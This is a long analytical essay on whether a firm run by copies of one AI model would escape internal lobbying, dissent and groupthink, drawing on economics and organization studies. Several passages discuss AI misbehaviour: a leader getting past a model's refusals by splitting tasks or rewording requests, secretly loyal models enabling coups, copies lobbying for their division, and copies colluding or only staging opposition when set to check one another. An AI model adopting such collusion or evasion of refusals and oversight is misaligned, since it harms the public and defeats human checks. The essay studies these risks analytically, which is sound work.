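return on the last euro in the strong division ÷ return on the last euro in the weak division = 1 + g/f

If each gains five cents per euro, the strong division's last euro may earn twice as much as the weak division's. If the chief executive acted fully for the owners, f would be 1 and the strong division's last euro could earn at most 1.05 times as much. So in this model, managers' lobbying causes large investment mistakes only if the chief executive's interests also differ from the owners'.

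In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, Scharfstein (1998) looked for this pattern in 165 conglomerates that existed in 1979. He measured an industry's investment opportunities by Q, the market value of its firms divided by the replacement cost of their assets. Manufacturing divisions tended to invest less than stand-alone firms in the same industry when Q was high, and more when it was low. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned little of the firm, as the model implies. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 were still independent, diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold off unrelated divisions, and their investment had become more like that of stand-alone firms.

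*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) explains the same pattern differently. In its model, division managers can either cooperate, for example by protecting a shared brand, or run the brand down to raise their own division's profits. Headquarters moves money to the weaker division to keep it cooperating. When the divisions have similar prospects, money flows to the better opportunities, but when their prospects differ widely, it can flow to the worst.

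Rajan and his co-authors tested this on 108,050 yearly observations of business segments from 1979 to 1993, according to *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), NBER's summary of their working paper. Diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable single-industry firms, and firms with more varied divisions were worth less than other diversified firms. But some conglomerates traded at a premium.

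Later researchers have disputed both the discount and the wasteful investment. Villalonga (2004) used business units built from data on individual establishments instead of the segments that firms report, and found a premium in a sample that had shown a discount. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024), in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, show that the usual method compares large, old conglomerates with small, young firms. Investors tend to pay less per unit of sales or assets for larger and older firms, so this mismatch alone creates a discount. When they matched firms by sales and age and weighted the result by returns, the discount was zero. *Reevaluating the conglomerate discount in Germany* (2025) reports a discount of 7.9–11.5% in about 6,000 firm-years, but no causal relationship between diversification and market value.

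The evidence on investment depends on whether an industry's independent firms are a good guide to the opportunities of a conglomerate's division. *Dissecting Conglomerates* (Boguth, Duchin and Simutin, 2016) estimated divisions' values from conglomerates' own market values. Suppose one conglomerate has one unit of business in each of two industries, and another has two units in the first industry and one in the second. The difference in their market values estimates what a unit of the first industry is worth inside a conglomerate. By this measure, conglomerates' investment followed opportunities closely. The published version, *Dissecting Conglomerate Valuations* (2022), attributes some of the difference between divisions and independent firms to conglomerates' ability to move money internally when outside finance is hard to get.

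Scharfstein and Stein mention a study that followed the same divisions before and after conglomerates spun them off. The divisions' investment was much less sensitive to their industry's Q before the spin-offs than after. Comparing the same divisions addresses the objection that divisions and independent firms are different businesses. It does not fully address Boguth and colleagues' objection, because a division's opportunities may change when it leaves the conglomerate.

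So there is reasonable evidence that conglomerates invest differently from independent firms, but not that politics is the main cause. Even a well-measured discount would also reflect the other differences between conglomerates and independent firms, so the 9.6% is not an estimate of what a company of copies would save.

### What copies would not need to fight over

The following points about copies are inferences from these theories, which economists built to explain people. An AI instance has no pay or career to lobby for. It also has no other employer to impress, so it could not improve its bargaining position as Scharfstein and Stein's managers do.

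Those managers also have power because the firm loses output if they leave. Headquarters can replace an instance with another that has the same weights and lose only what the first had in its context, though that could be a lot. If the safety instance has kept notes that others cannot use, headquarters will lose much of its work by replacing it. Scharfstein and Stein describe human managers who make themselves hard to replace by keeping confusing accounts. An instance might do the same by accident, so a company of copies would have a reason to insist on clear, shared records.

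The most general reason to expect savings is that copies with the same aim would have a D of zero in Powell's formula. D is the gap between what two members would choose if they believed the same things, and when it is zero, nobody slants information, however high the stakes and whoever has control. Such copies may still disagree because they know different things, but D excludes those disagreements, which give the copies a reason to share what they know rather than distort it.

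Such a company could also drop rules that exist only to prevent lobbying. Its chief executive could consult every division, change the budget mid-year, and give all the money to the best project. It could buy a firm like Houston Oil without a quarrel over bonuses, at least after copies had replaced the acquired staff. Selective intervention, which Milgrom and Roberts thought impossible in a human firm, might then work.

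Central authority would still have other drawbacks. Milgrom and Roberts note that managers sometimes interfere because they feel that managing is what the firm pays them to do. An instance instructed to manage a division might interfere for a similar reason, even with no private interest in the result. Reading messages would also take time, even if they were all honest.

### How lobbying could return

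A developer could easily bring the conflict back by scoring each instance on its own division's results. Suppose that in the earlier example B's instance can win the money by spending €8 million on lobbying while A's instance stays quiet. B's return rises from nothing to €110 million, and the company's net return falls from €130 million to €102 million. If the instance's score gives weight v to its own division's return and 1 − v to the company's, lobbying raises the score when

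110v > 28(1 − v)

This is true for any v above about 0.20. An instance that gave the company's interest four-fifths of the weight in its decisions, or slightly less, would be close to lobbying against that interest.

How instances are scored makes a large difference. If headquarters charged B for the €100 million B received, B's result would rise by only €10 million, and v would have to exceed about 0.74. Scoring every instance on the company's result alone would remove the motive. But one instance among thousands has little effect on that result, so it would be a poor measure of how well the instance did its job. Developers would therefore have a practical reason to use narrower scores, much as human firms do.

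Training on such scores could have more lasting effects than an instruction to maximize a division's return. If the sales and safety divisions used separate fine-tunes, each might learn to favour its own division. If the company trained one model on the scores of every division, all the copies might learn to favour whichever division they worked in. This goal is indexical, so copies in different divisions would still compete despite having identical weights.

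Competition for compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, might have a similar effect. Almost any task goes better with more compute, so an instance that aims only to do its own task well has a reason to exaggerate its need. Headquarters could respond with fixed quotas, but these would have the same drawback as the even split. If the company had €100 million worth of compute to divide and the same returns as before, it would again end up with €120 million.

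The people in charge could also bring their own interests. If a human sales director with a bonus directs the sales instances, the instances may lobby on the director's behalf, and they would make lobbying easier. This could increase the total waste. In a version of Powell's formula in which slanting the evidence takes half the resources, the head of safety slants it by eight weeks instead of four. Doubling the slant would normally quadruple the resources used, so at half the rate the total doubles, from 8 to 16.

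Removing the motive to lobby might also have a drawback. In their 1988 article, Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that attempts at influence can benefit an organization. For example, a head of safety who expects to be blamed if there is a fire has reason to look hard for faults as well as to exaggerate them.

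## The view that internal conflict restrains firms from doing harm

A head of safety who loses the argument over the launch date can still refuse to sign the release form, take weeks over the paperwork, send the test reports to a journalist, resign, or testify in court after a fire. All of these would cost the heater company money, but they might also protect its customers, who have no vote on the launch and never see the test reports.

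Some writers think conflict inside organizations protects people outside them. A leader cannot carry out a large plan alone. A leader who wants to sell heaters the company knows are dangerous needs testers to keep quiet, clerks to file false certificates and lawyers to mislead the regulator, and any of them might refuse. If copies of one obedient model did all these jobs, the leader might not need to persuade anyone.

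### How reluctant subordinates discipline a leader

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, model an organization with two members. A decision-maker, who has some information about which project would succeed, chooses one, and an implementer carries it out. Each may prefer some projects to others. When their preferences differ, the implementer may be reluctant to carry out the chosen project, and having to allow for this can make the decision-maker pay more attention to the evidence.

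To illustrate with an example that is not from the paper, suppose the heater will succeed if the company launches it in the right month, which is equally likely to be October or February. The test reports point to the right month 70% of the time. The chief executive gains three times as much from a successful October launch as from a successful February one. Staff who dislike a plan put in half the effort, which halves its chance of success.

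If the reports favour February, October still has a 30% chance of being right. If the staff work equally hard on either plan, October is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the chief executive and February is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the chief executive ignores the reports. If the staff would rather wait, October is worth 0.45, so the chief executive waits.

| Who carries out the plan | What the chief executive does | Chance of a successful launch |
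|---|---|---|
| Staff who also prefer October | Always launches in October | 50% |
| Staff who prefer February | Follows the test reports | 52.5% |
| Copies that work equally hard on any order | Always launches in October | 50% |
| The same copies, under a chief executive with no favourite month | Follows the test reports | 70% |

The staff who prefer February improve the result only slightly, because they work half-heartedly on October launches even when October is right. If they put in 40% of full effort instead of half, the chance of success would fall to 49% and the company would do better with staff who agreed with the chief executive. Landier and colleagues treat this loss of motivation as the drawback of dissent. They also find that dissent makes the leader's choices more credible, which is a second benefit. Staff who know that the chief executive had to reckon with their opposition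 have more reason to believe that the evidence supports an October launch.

Obedient copies do best of all in this example, but only under a chief executive who follows the evidence without any pressure from below.

Acharya, Myers and Rajan (2010), in *The Internal Governance of Firms*, show how subordinates can restrain even an entirely selfish chief executive. Their chief executive is about to retire and can take whatever the firm does not invest. A younger manager expects to inherit the job. If the chief executive leaves capital of k behind, the chief executive's take is

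C(k₀, s) + k₀ − k

where k₀ is the capital the firm started with, s is the manager's effort and C is this year's cash, which rises with both. The manager gets nothing this year and works only to make the firm more valuable next year. So the chief executive has a reason to leave something behind, provided that more capital makes the manager work harder.

Suppose the manager responds so that this year's cash is 6√k million euros when the chief executive leaves k million. If the chief executive leaves nothing, no cash comes in. The best choice is to leave €9 million, which brings in €18 million and lets the chief executive keep €9 million on top of k₀. If the manager is instead an AI instance that works just as hard whatever happens to the company, the €18 million comes in anyway, and the chief executive can take all of it and leave nothing.

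Rajan (2009) writes in *Internal Governance of Firms* that "The CEO has to give his subordinates a reason to follow". This restraint on the chief executive works best when both the chief executive and the manager help generate the firm's cash. It also needs managers who expect to still be at the firm later, as they often are. Among large US firms, nearly 80% of new chief executives had been one of the firm's other top executives the year before.

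In this model, internal conflict protects outsiders less than it protects the firm. A manager who hopes to inherit the heater company wants it to survive, and may therefore help hide the overheating fault.

### Evidence from executives and whistleblowers

Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, looked for evidence that top executives restrain the chief executive in real firms. They called a top executive independent if he or she had joined the firm before it appointed the current chief executive. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. These results held after controlling for the independence of the board.

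Fraud follows a similar pattern. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, found that the more of a firm's top executives and directors the chief executive had appointed, the more likely the firm was to commit fraud and the less likely anyone was to detect it. To test whether the appointments caused the difference, they used deaths of executives and directors, which open posts for reasons unrelated to fraud, and the result held. Loyal appointees also seem to protect the chief executive after a fraud comes out. A chief executive who had appointed all four other top executives was 30% less likely to lose the job than one who had appointed none, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013).

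Ties from a shared school or former employer, by contrast, mostly had no significant relation to detection. Copies of one AI model have much more similar backgrounds than people with these ties, but it is very uncertain whether the finding carries over to AI. If it does, similarity alone would be less of a worry than a workforce that one leader had selected or trained.

Employees can also report wrongdoing outside the firm. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the firm's board or management. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the media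 and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices such fraud, exposed 7%.

Whistleblowers often suffered for exposing fraud. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

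The 17% figure may understate how often employees expose fraud, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit. The study also could not count frauds that managers never attempted for fear that someone would talk, which is where the restraint would matter most. But few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, as Dyck and colleagues point out, so most of the people who knew evidently kept quiet.

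An AI instance has no career to lose, so it might speak up more readily than a person would. It would need training that disposes it to speak up, and a way to reach someone outside the company.

### Dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Staff at two leading AI companies have recently resigned in protest, criticized their employers in public and talked to reporters. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

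Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He personally put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

David Robinson left OpenAI the next month, after writing the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes an essay in which he wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough". He said OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI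 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's departure.

By November, the doubts had spread well beyond two people. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

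The public learned a good deal from the dissent, but it is hard to tell how much it restrained either company. None of these reports credits Coxon or Robinson with stopping a model, and Anthropic did not say that pressure from staff caused its delay. Coxon's account of his colleagues also suggests a weakness in this kind of restraint, because people have less reason to refuse a job if they expect somebody else to do it anyway. AI could make that expectation more accurate, and a resignation hurts a company less when a model can take over the work.

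### Seizing power without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to an extreme case, the seizure of a country. People who attempt a coup have always needed others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The paper argues that AI systems able to do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation, so a very small group, or even one person, could take power.

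They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or the head of an AI company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could also secretly train a model to be loyal to one person while appearing to serve the government. If that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks better than their opponents.

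A secret loyalty is especially dangerous in an AI model that runs as many copies, because every copy would share it. A plotter who wants to corrupt a human army has to win over one officer after another, and any of them may report the attempt. If one model ran the army's logistics, communications and drones, the plotter would have to corrupt only that model, and only once.

The argument is a forecast, and no one has yet taken power this way. It also depends on whom the copies obey rather than on their being copies. So Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to check them for hidden loyalties, and to give several parties access to the strongest systems. The last proposal partly resembles James Madison's case for setting officials' ambitions against one another.

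### When division causes or hides harm

Internal conflict doesn't always protect outsiders. A sales director who rushes a dangerous heater into the shops can hold up a recall with the same delays and objections that colleagues could have used to stop the heater's release.

Dissent can also fail to prevent a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead.

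In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that over several years engineers and managers had seen damaged seals come back from successful flights and had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance, and rejected the explanation, which many people had accepted, that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organization divides work and passes on information can keep people from seeing how serious a problem is. The officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

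Something similar happened at General Motors, according to the lawyer Anton Valukas's 2014 report to its board. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position and cut the engine while the car was moving. Engineers classed this as a customer convenience issue because they did not realize that it also disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch but kept the old part number, which misled colleagues who later tried to find out why the airbags had failed. The company did not begin its recall until 2014, and a compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

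Both organizations had people with different views and interests, but they had trouble getting what one group knew to the people who needed it. Copies could have an advantage, since an instance investigating airbags could read every document about switches and would have no department to protect. But copies might be as prone as people to the normalization of deviance. If each new safety instance read in its predecessors' notes that they had passed heaters with slight overheating, it might pass one that overheated slightly more.

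### The same refusal in every post

Defenders of copies have a stronger reply, which is that human dissenters are few, while a well-trained model might refuse in every post at once. Suppose that a harmful plan needs n people, that each has a chance p of refusing, independently of the others, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that the plan fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs 20 people fails 64% of the time, and a plan that needs 100 people almost always fails. This is the most favourable version of the case for friction. In practice, a leader can choose accomplices who are unlikely to refuse, and people who see their colleagues going along may do the same.

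When copies of one model fill the posts, the number of posts hardly matters. A model disposed to refuse this kind of plan will stop it at the first post if it recognizes the plan, while a model disposed to comply will let the leader fill 20 posts or 20,000. Out of ten such plans, the human firm would stop about six, whereas the firm of copies might stop all ten or none.

If the copies share a good disposition, the leader of the heater company could not find a tester willing to falsify the reports. Every tester, clerk and lawyer would refuse, and none of them would need a $35 million reward to do the right thing.

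Even then, the leader could get around a refusal. The leader could divide the plan into pieces that look harmless, so that no instance sees enough to object, or keep rewording the request. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past the model's refusal, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, and the leader can then send the wording that works to every instance. A person who refused would remember the earlier requests and could warn colleagues, but an instance that starts fresh has no record of them unless somebody keeps one. The leader might also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. So a good disposition protects outsiders only if the leader cannot freely change the weights and someone independent of the leader sees the refusals. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's models refuse consistently when they work in teams.

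A well-meaning model can also be wrong. If it mistook a recall notice for a breach of customers' privacy, its copies would block the notice in every department. Someone would need the power to overrule the model, but a person planning a coup would want that power too.

If the copies share a bad disposition, or are loyal to a bad leader, the company loses all internal restraint. Nobody refuses or leaks, and an internal audit by more copies may find nothing. Regulators, journalists and short sellers would still scrutinize the company, but they would probably catch less than they do now, since some of what they find today may come from employees. To make up for this, they would need direct access to the company's records, which a human whistleblower can sometimes supply without permission.

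## The view that separate roles would divide even identical workers

One tradition in the study of organizations traces factions more to how an organization divides its work than to who its members are. On this view, if the heater company staffed both divisions with identical people, they could soon be arguing about the launch date again. This gives reason to doubt that copies would all refuse a harmful plan, or all carry it out, because that idea assumes they behave alike in every role.

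### How a task becomes a goal

In *Organizations*, March and Simon describe how separate roles can divide workers even when no one is selfish. A tester can't do much with an aim like "make the company prosper", because nobody can tell how much one more test would help. The company therefore gives the tester a measurable aim, such as finding faults. Over time the tester judges every proposal by that aim, even when the proposal matters to the company for other reasons. This is subgoal identification, the tendency of people in a department to treat its assigned task as the goal of the whole organization.

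March and Simon thought that three things reinforce a department's focus on its own goals. People notice facts that fit what they are already attending to and explain away others. They talk mostly to colleagues in their own department, who have seen the same facts. The division of labour also limits which facts reach them. Copies may or may not explain away awkward facts as people do, but copies in different roles would receive different facts from the company's first day.

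Suppose that an October launch would earn €5 million more than waiting, but might lead to a recall costing €20 million, which waiting would avoid. Waiting makes sense if the chance of a recall is above 25%, and every instance initially puts it at 10%. The safety instances then see two heaters overheat, which is four times as likely if the design has a fault serious enough to force a recall. Their odds of a recall rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%, so they want to wait, while the sales instances are still at 10% and want to launch.

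Sharing the test reports would end this disagreement unless the sales instances were also instructed to count only half the cost of a recall, because another division pays the rest. They would then put the expected cost of a recall at about €3 million and still want to launch, because they would now have an aim of their own.

In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn looked for signs of subgoal identification among managers. The chapter *I'll See It When I Believe It* describes how 23 middle managers, six in sales and 17 in other jobs, read a long case about a steel company and picked the problem that a new president should deal with first. Sales was the top problem for 83% of the sales managers, but for only 29% of the others.

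Five of the six sales managers gave that answer, as did five of the other 17. If departments made no difference, the chance of at least five of those ten answers coming from sales managers would be about 3.5%. Lobbying is an unlikely explanation, because the case was an exercise and nobody's budget depended on the answer. But people who already thought in terms of sales may have been more likely to choose a career in it, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the job from that of the person. A researcher could separate the two with copies of one AI model, because the copies are identical before they get their roles.

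Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. James Walsh reached a different conclusion in the 1980s. *The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) repeated both studies and attributed the disagreement to differences in their procedures. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. Experience in an area was mostly associated with seeing less, which suggests that it can teach people what to overlook. A field study, *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), found that executives' experience had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments.

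So the 1958 result is weak evidence for a general law. The later studies don't settle the question for copies either, because they concern experience built up over a career, and a new instance has a present assignment but no such experience. The most useful finding for a company of copies may be that the way someone asks a question affects how narrow the answer is. Asking each instance for five problems instead of one would take little extra effort.

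### Departments that face different conditions

Departments can also come to differ because each adapts well to its own work. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries, where different departments dealt with different parts of the outside world. Researchers may wait years to learn whether an idea works, while factory workers know by the end of the shift whether a machine has jammed. Managers adopt goals, time horizons and ways of dealing with colleagues that suit these conditions. Lawrence and Lorsch called the resulting differences "differentiation".

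They did not treat differentiation as a fault. In industries where conditions changed quickly, the most successful firms had departments that differed a great deal and also worked together well. That cooperation took effort, and some firms had people or whole departments whose main job was to coordinate the others. A firm that made all its departments think alike would have had fewer quarrels but might have done each job worse.

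Copies would face the same outside conditions as human staff. Retailers want an answer this week, while some faults appear only after a heater has run for a thousand hours. A sensible company might give its sales instances short deadlines and a record of recent orders, and its safety instances long deadlines and a record of old failures. It would then have deliberately created some of the differences that Lawrence and Lorsch found. If it also fine-tuned a separate copy on each division's results, the copies' weights would differ too.

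### Where you stand depends on where you sit

The political scientist Graham Allison applied similar reasoning to governments in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People usually explain a government's action as if one person had chosen it for a reason. Allison set out two alternatives. In one, the action is the output of organizations following their routines. In the other, the bureaucratic-politics model, it is the result of bargaining among officials who share power and see different sides of the problem, and it may be something none of them wanted.

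Allison's officials also have careers and reputations to think about, but many fight for what they sincerely believe is right for the country, unlike the managers in the theory of influence costs, who lobby for private benefit. Their jobs shape what they believe. Allison summed this up in the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". For example, when Congress examined the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, an admiral called it a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary of the Air Force said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach.

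The missile crisis is another example. On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where some analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The State Department wanted a less risky way to look, and the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. All these officials presumably wanted to know whether the missiles were there, but the flight that found them did not take place until 14 October, ten days after the decision.

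The maxim is often called Miles's law, after Rufus Miles, an American budget official. In Miles's account of its origin, a budget examiner who had been especially critical of one agency took a job there and was soon defending it. This is about the closest human parallel to two copies working in different departments, because the same person held both jobs. But it is only an anecdote, and the examiner's employer, colleagues and prospects all changed at once.

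Allison's critics think the model gives position too much weight. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three of his models and concluded that each needs substantial reformulation. One difficulty is that presidents choose their advisers, and a president who appoints people with similar preferences can expect less conflict between departments than the maxim implies. A company of copies would be the extreme case of such selection.

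The records of Cold War crises support only part of the maxim. State Department officials told presidents more about an adversary's politics, and military advisers told them more about its forces. But when the State Department and the Pentagon's civilian leaders disagreed about how much force to use, the State Department took the more aggressive side nearly as often. So at least in a crisis, an adviser's job seems to predict what the adviser knows better than what the adviser wants. If the same were true of copies, they would settle many of their disputes by sharing files.

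### From a job to a set of instructions

A role may have a stronger effect on an AI instance than on a person. In *Bounded rationality and organizational learning* (1989), Herbert Simon treats a role as a set of premises for making decisions rather than a list of tasks. These premises cover what to aim for, where to look for facts and how to reason about them. For a person, they compete with many others. The head of sales may have started in the test lab, eat lunch with someone from safety, and have one of the heaters in a child's bedroom.

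An instance has fewer competing premises than a human employee, because the company writes its instructions and decides which files it can open. If the instructions mention only orders and the files contain only retailers' letters, nothing the instance sees counts against a launch, and it cannot overhear worried colleagues in the corridor as a person might. In this sense, a role may define an instance more completely than a job defines a person.

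The copies' shared weights counteract this division. They hold what the model learned in training, including a good deal about product recalls and why sales departments underestimate them. A sales instance can therefore guess what the safety division would say without hearing from it. That doesn't establish how much this knowledge affects what the instance does, since a human sales director could often make the same guess.

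When copies have the same information and the same aim, they often agree without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) had agents built on identical models choose goals on a shared map. When two agents wanted the same goal, each separately named the one that should have it. For five of the seven models tested, the agents agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of these conflicts, and the best model reached 99%. This suggests that much of the division among copies would come from the different information and aims a company gives them. But the experiment gave the agents a common interest, and even then two of the models fell short of 90%.

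### Why a copy might hold its role loosely

Miles's examiner had a salary and career to protect at the new agency, and perhaps a family that depended on them. An instance has only its instructions, which the company can rewrite in a moment. The company could even have every instance work in sales in the morning and safety in the afternoon.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which covers software agents in general, treats fixed roles as a human limitation that developers have copied for no good reason. It argues that people need retraining when they change roles, whereas an agent can go from architect to analyst at "zero switching cost". In its experiments, however, agents with almost total autonomy scored worst, at 0.503, while agents that worked in sequence within limits scored 0.724 in a pilot. The paper also proposes that only humans should set an AI organization's mission and values,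 while the agents adjust how they coordinate. This would give agents a common purpose even as their roles change.

But a role that is easy to change can still have a strong effect while it lasts. A barrister may prosecute one week and defend the next, and argue hard both times. Copies might similarly have a real conflict over the launch date but hold no grudge afterwards. Human factions often outlive the disputes that started them, because their members remember old defeats and owe one another favours. Copies would carry these memories and obligations forward only through their notes or further training, and a company can reset copies to prevent drift.

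It also matters who can rewrite the role. If the sales director writes the sales instances' instructions, headquarters may have to persuade the director before it can change them.

### What an instance might identify with

An instance might follow its role or share an aim with the whole company, as the argument so far has assumed, but it might also side with other copies because it regards them as itself. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit (2025) argues that people apply human ideas of the individual to AI systems, and that these ideas often don't fit. The essay is named after Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. One can count each trunk as a tree or the whole grove as one organism, depending on the purpose.

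There are even more possible answers to what counts as the individual in an AI system. It might be one conversation, all instances with the same weights, or a family of models that the developer keeps updating. It might also be a character, the stable personality that a model presents. The same weights can support several characters, and Kulveit thinks developers could recreate one character fairly faithfully on different weights. Models from different developers might also resemble one another enough to act as a loose collective. The consequences for loyalty in the following table are inferences from this list.

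| What the instance regards as itself | Where its loyalty might lie | At the heater company |
|---|---|---|
| This session | Its own task and the person it serves | Sales and safety instances have no special tie |
| The weights | All instances of the same model | The two divisions side with each other, but perhaps not with a fine-tune |
| The model family | Fine-tunes and later versions too | Separate sales and safety fine-tunes still side with each other |
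| The character | Anything with the same personality, whatever its weights | A "keen seller" and a "strict tester" may be strangers despite having the same weights |
| AI systems in general | Models from other developers too | The instances may side with a retailer's AI against the company's owners |

Whether indexical goals cause conflict also depends on what an instance means by "I". An instance that wants to be the one who helps its user will compete with other copies if "I" means its current session. If "I" means the weights they share, another copy's success counts as its own, and this source of conflict disappears.

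Kulveit suggests an experiment to show why similar minds might make poor opponents. A person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence, scoring a point for every hit. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is hard, because the person controlling one hand knows too much about the other. A company that sets one copy to check another might likewise get only the appearance of opposition. However, both hands share one brain from moment to moment, while two copies can have entirely separate files, which weakens the comparison.

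Copies might also cooperate without exchanging messages. An instance inclined to delay a launch can treat its inclination as evidence that similar instances will delay too, which gives it more reason to delay. This could make copies loyal to one another even when their instructions make them rivals. Kulveit suggests this as a possibility but reports no test of it.

The essay also warns that people may make the opposite mistake and credit a model with a more stable identity than it has. A model's behaviour changes with its context and with whom it thinks it is talking to, and a role might even become its identity. Kulveit compares a character to a secret agent's cover, which after decades may feel more real to the agent than the original self. A sales instance that worked for years from its own notes might change in a similar way.

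Training could instead lead copies to cooperate across roles. A commenter under the essay pointed out that a model trained on large tasks will often have to hand parts of them to other instances of itself. It may then learn to act as one part of a larger agent, and keep that habit even when a company sets its copies against one another. The commenter compared this to patients whose brain hemispheres still largely cooperate after surgeons have separated them. With this habit, copies assigned to safety might treat the sales division's deadline as their own.

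## The view that groups of similar minds judge badly

Suppose that roles fail to divide the copies, and every instance at the heater company thinks October is the right month to launch. They decide within a minute, and nobody lobbies or delays the paperwork. The decision could still be wrong, and if all the instances think alike, perhaps none of them will notice. This worry is about mistakes rather than wrongdoing, so it applies even to a company whose members are all honest and want the same thing.

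### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with some of the most capable people in American government. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink* (1971), blamed the way they had discussed it. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. He thought this happens mainly because members have taken on the group's norms and are inclined to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, and less because they fear punishment.

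The management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022), in another article titled *Groupthink*, lists the conditions for groupthink in Janis's full theory. The group must be cohesive, though cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a plan, if it has no methodical procedure, and if its members share a background and an ideology. Stress also contributes, especially when the group sees little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. Copies of one model would share more of their background than the members of any human group.

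Janis found eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take their own side's morality for granted. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, keep quiet about their own doubts and mistake other people's silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information.

Kennedy's advisers believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in its support. All three beliefs were false, and no adviser questioned the CIA's planners about them. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a party and told him not to push his objections further.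 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, knew that three officials outside the group had strong objections but did not pass them on.

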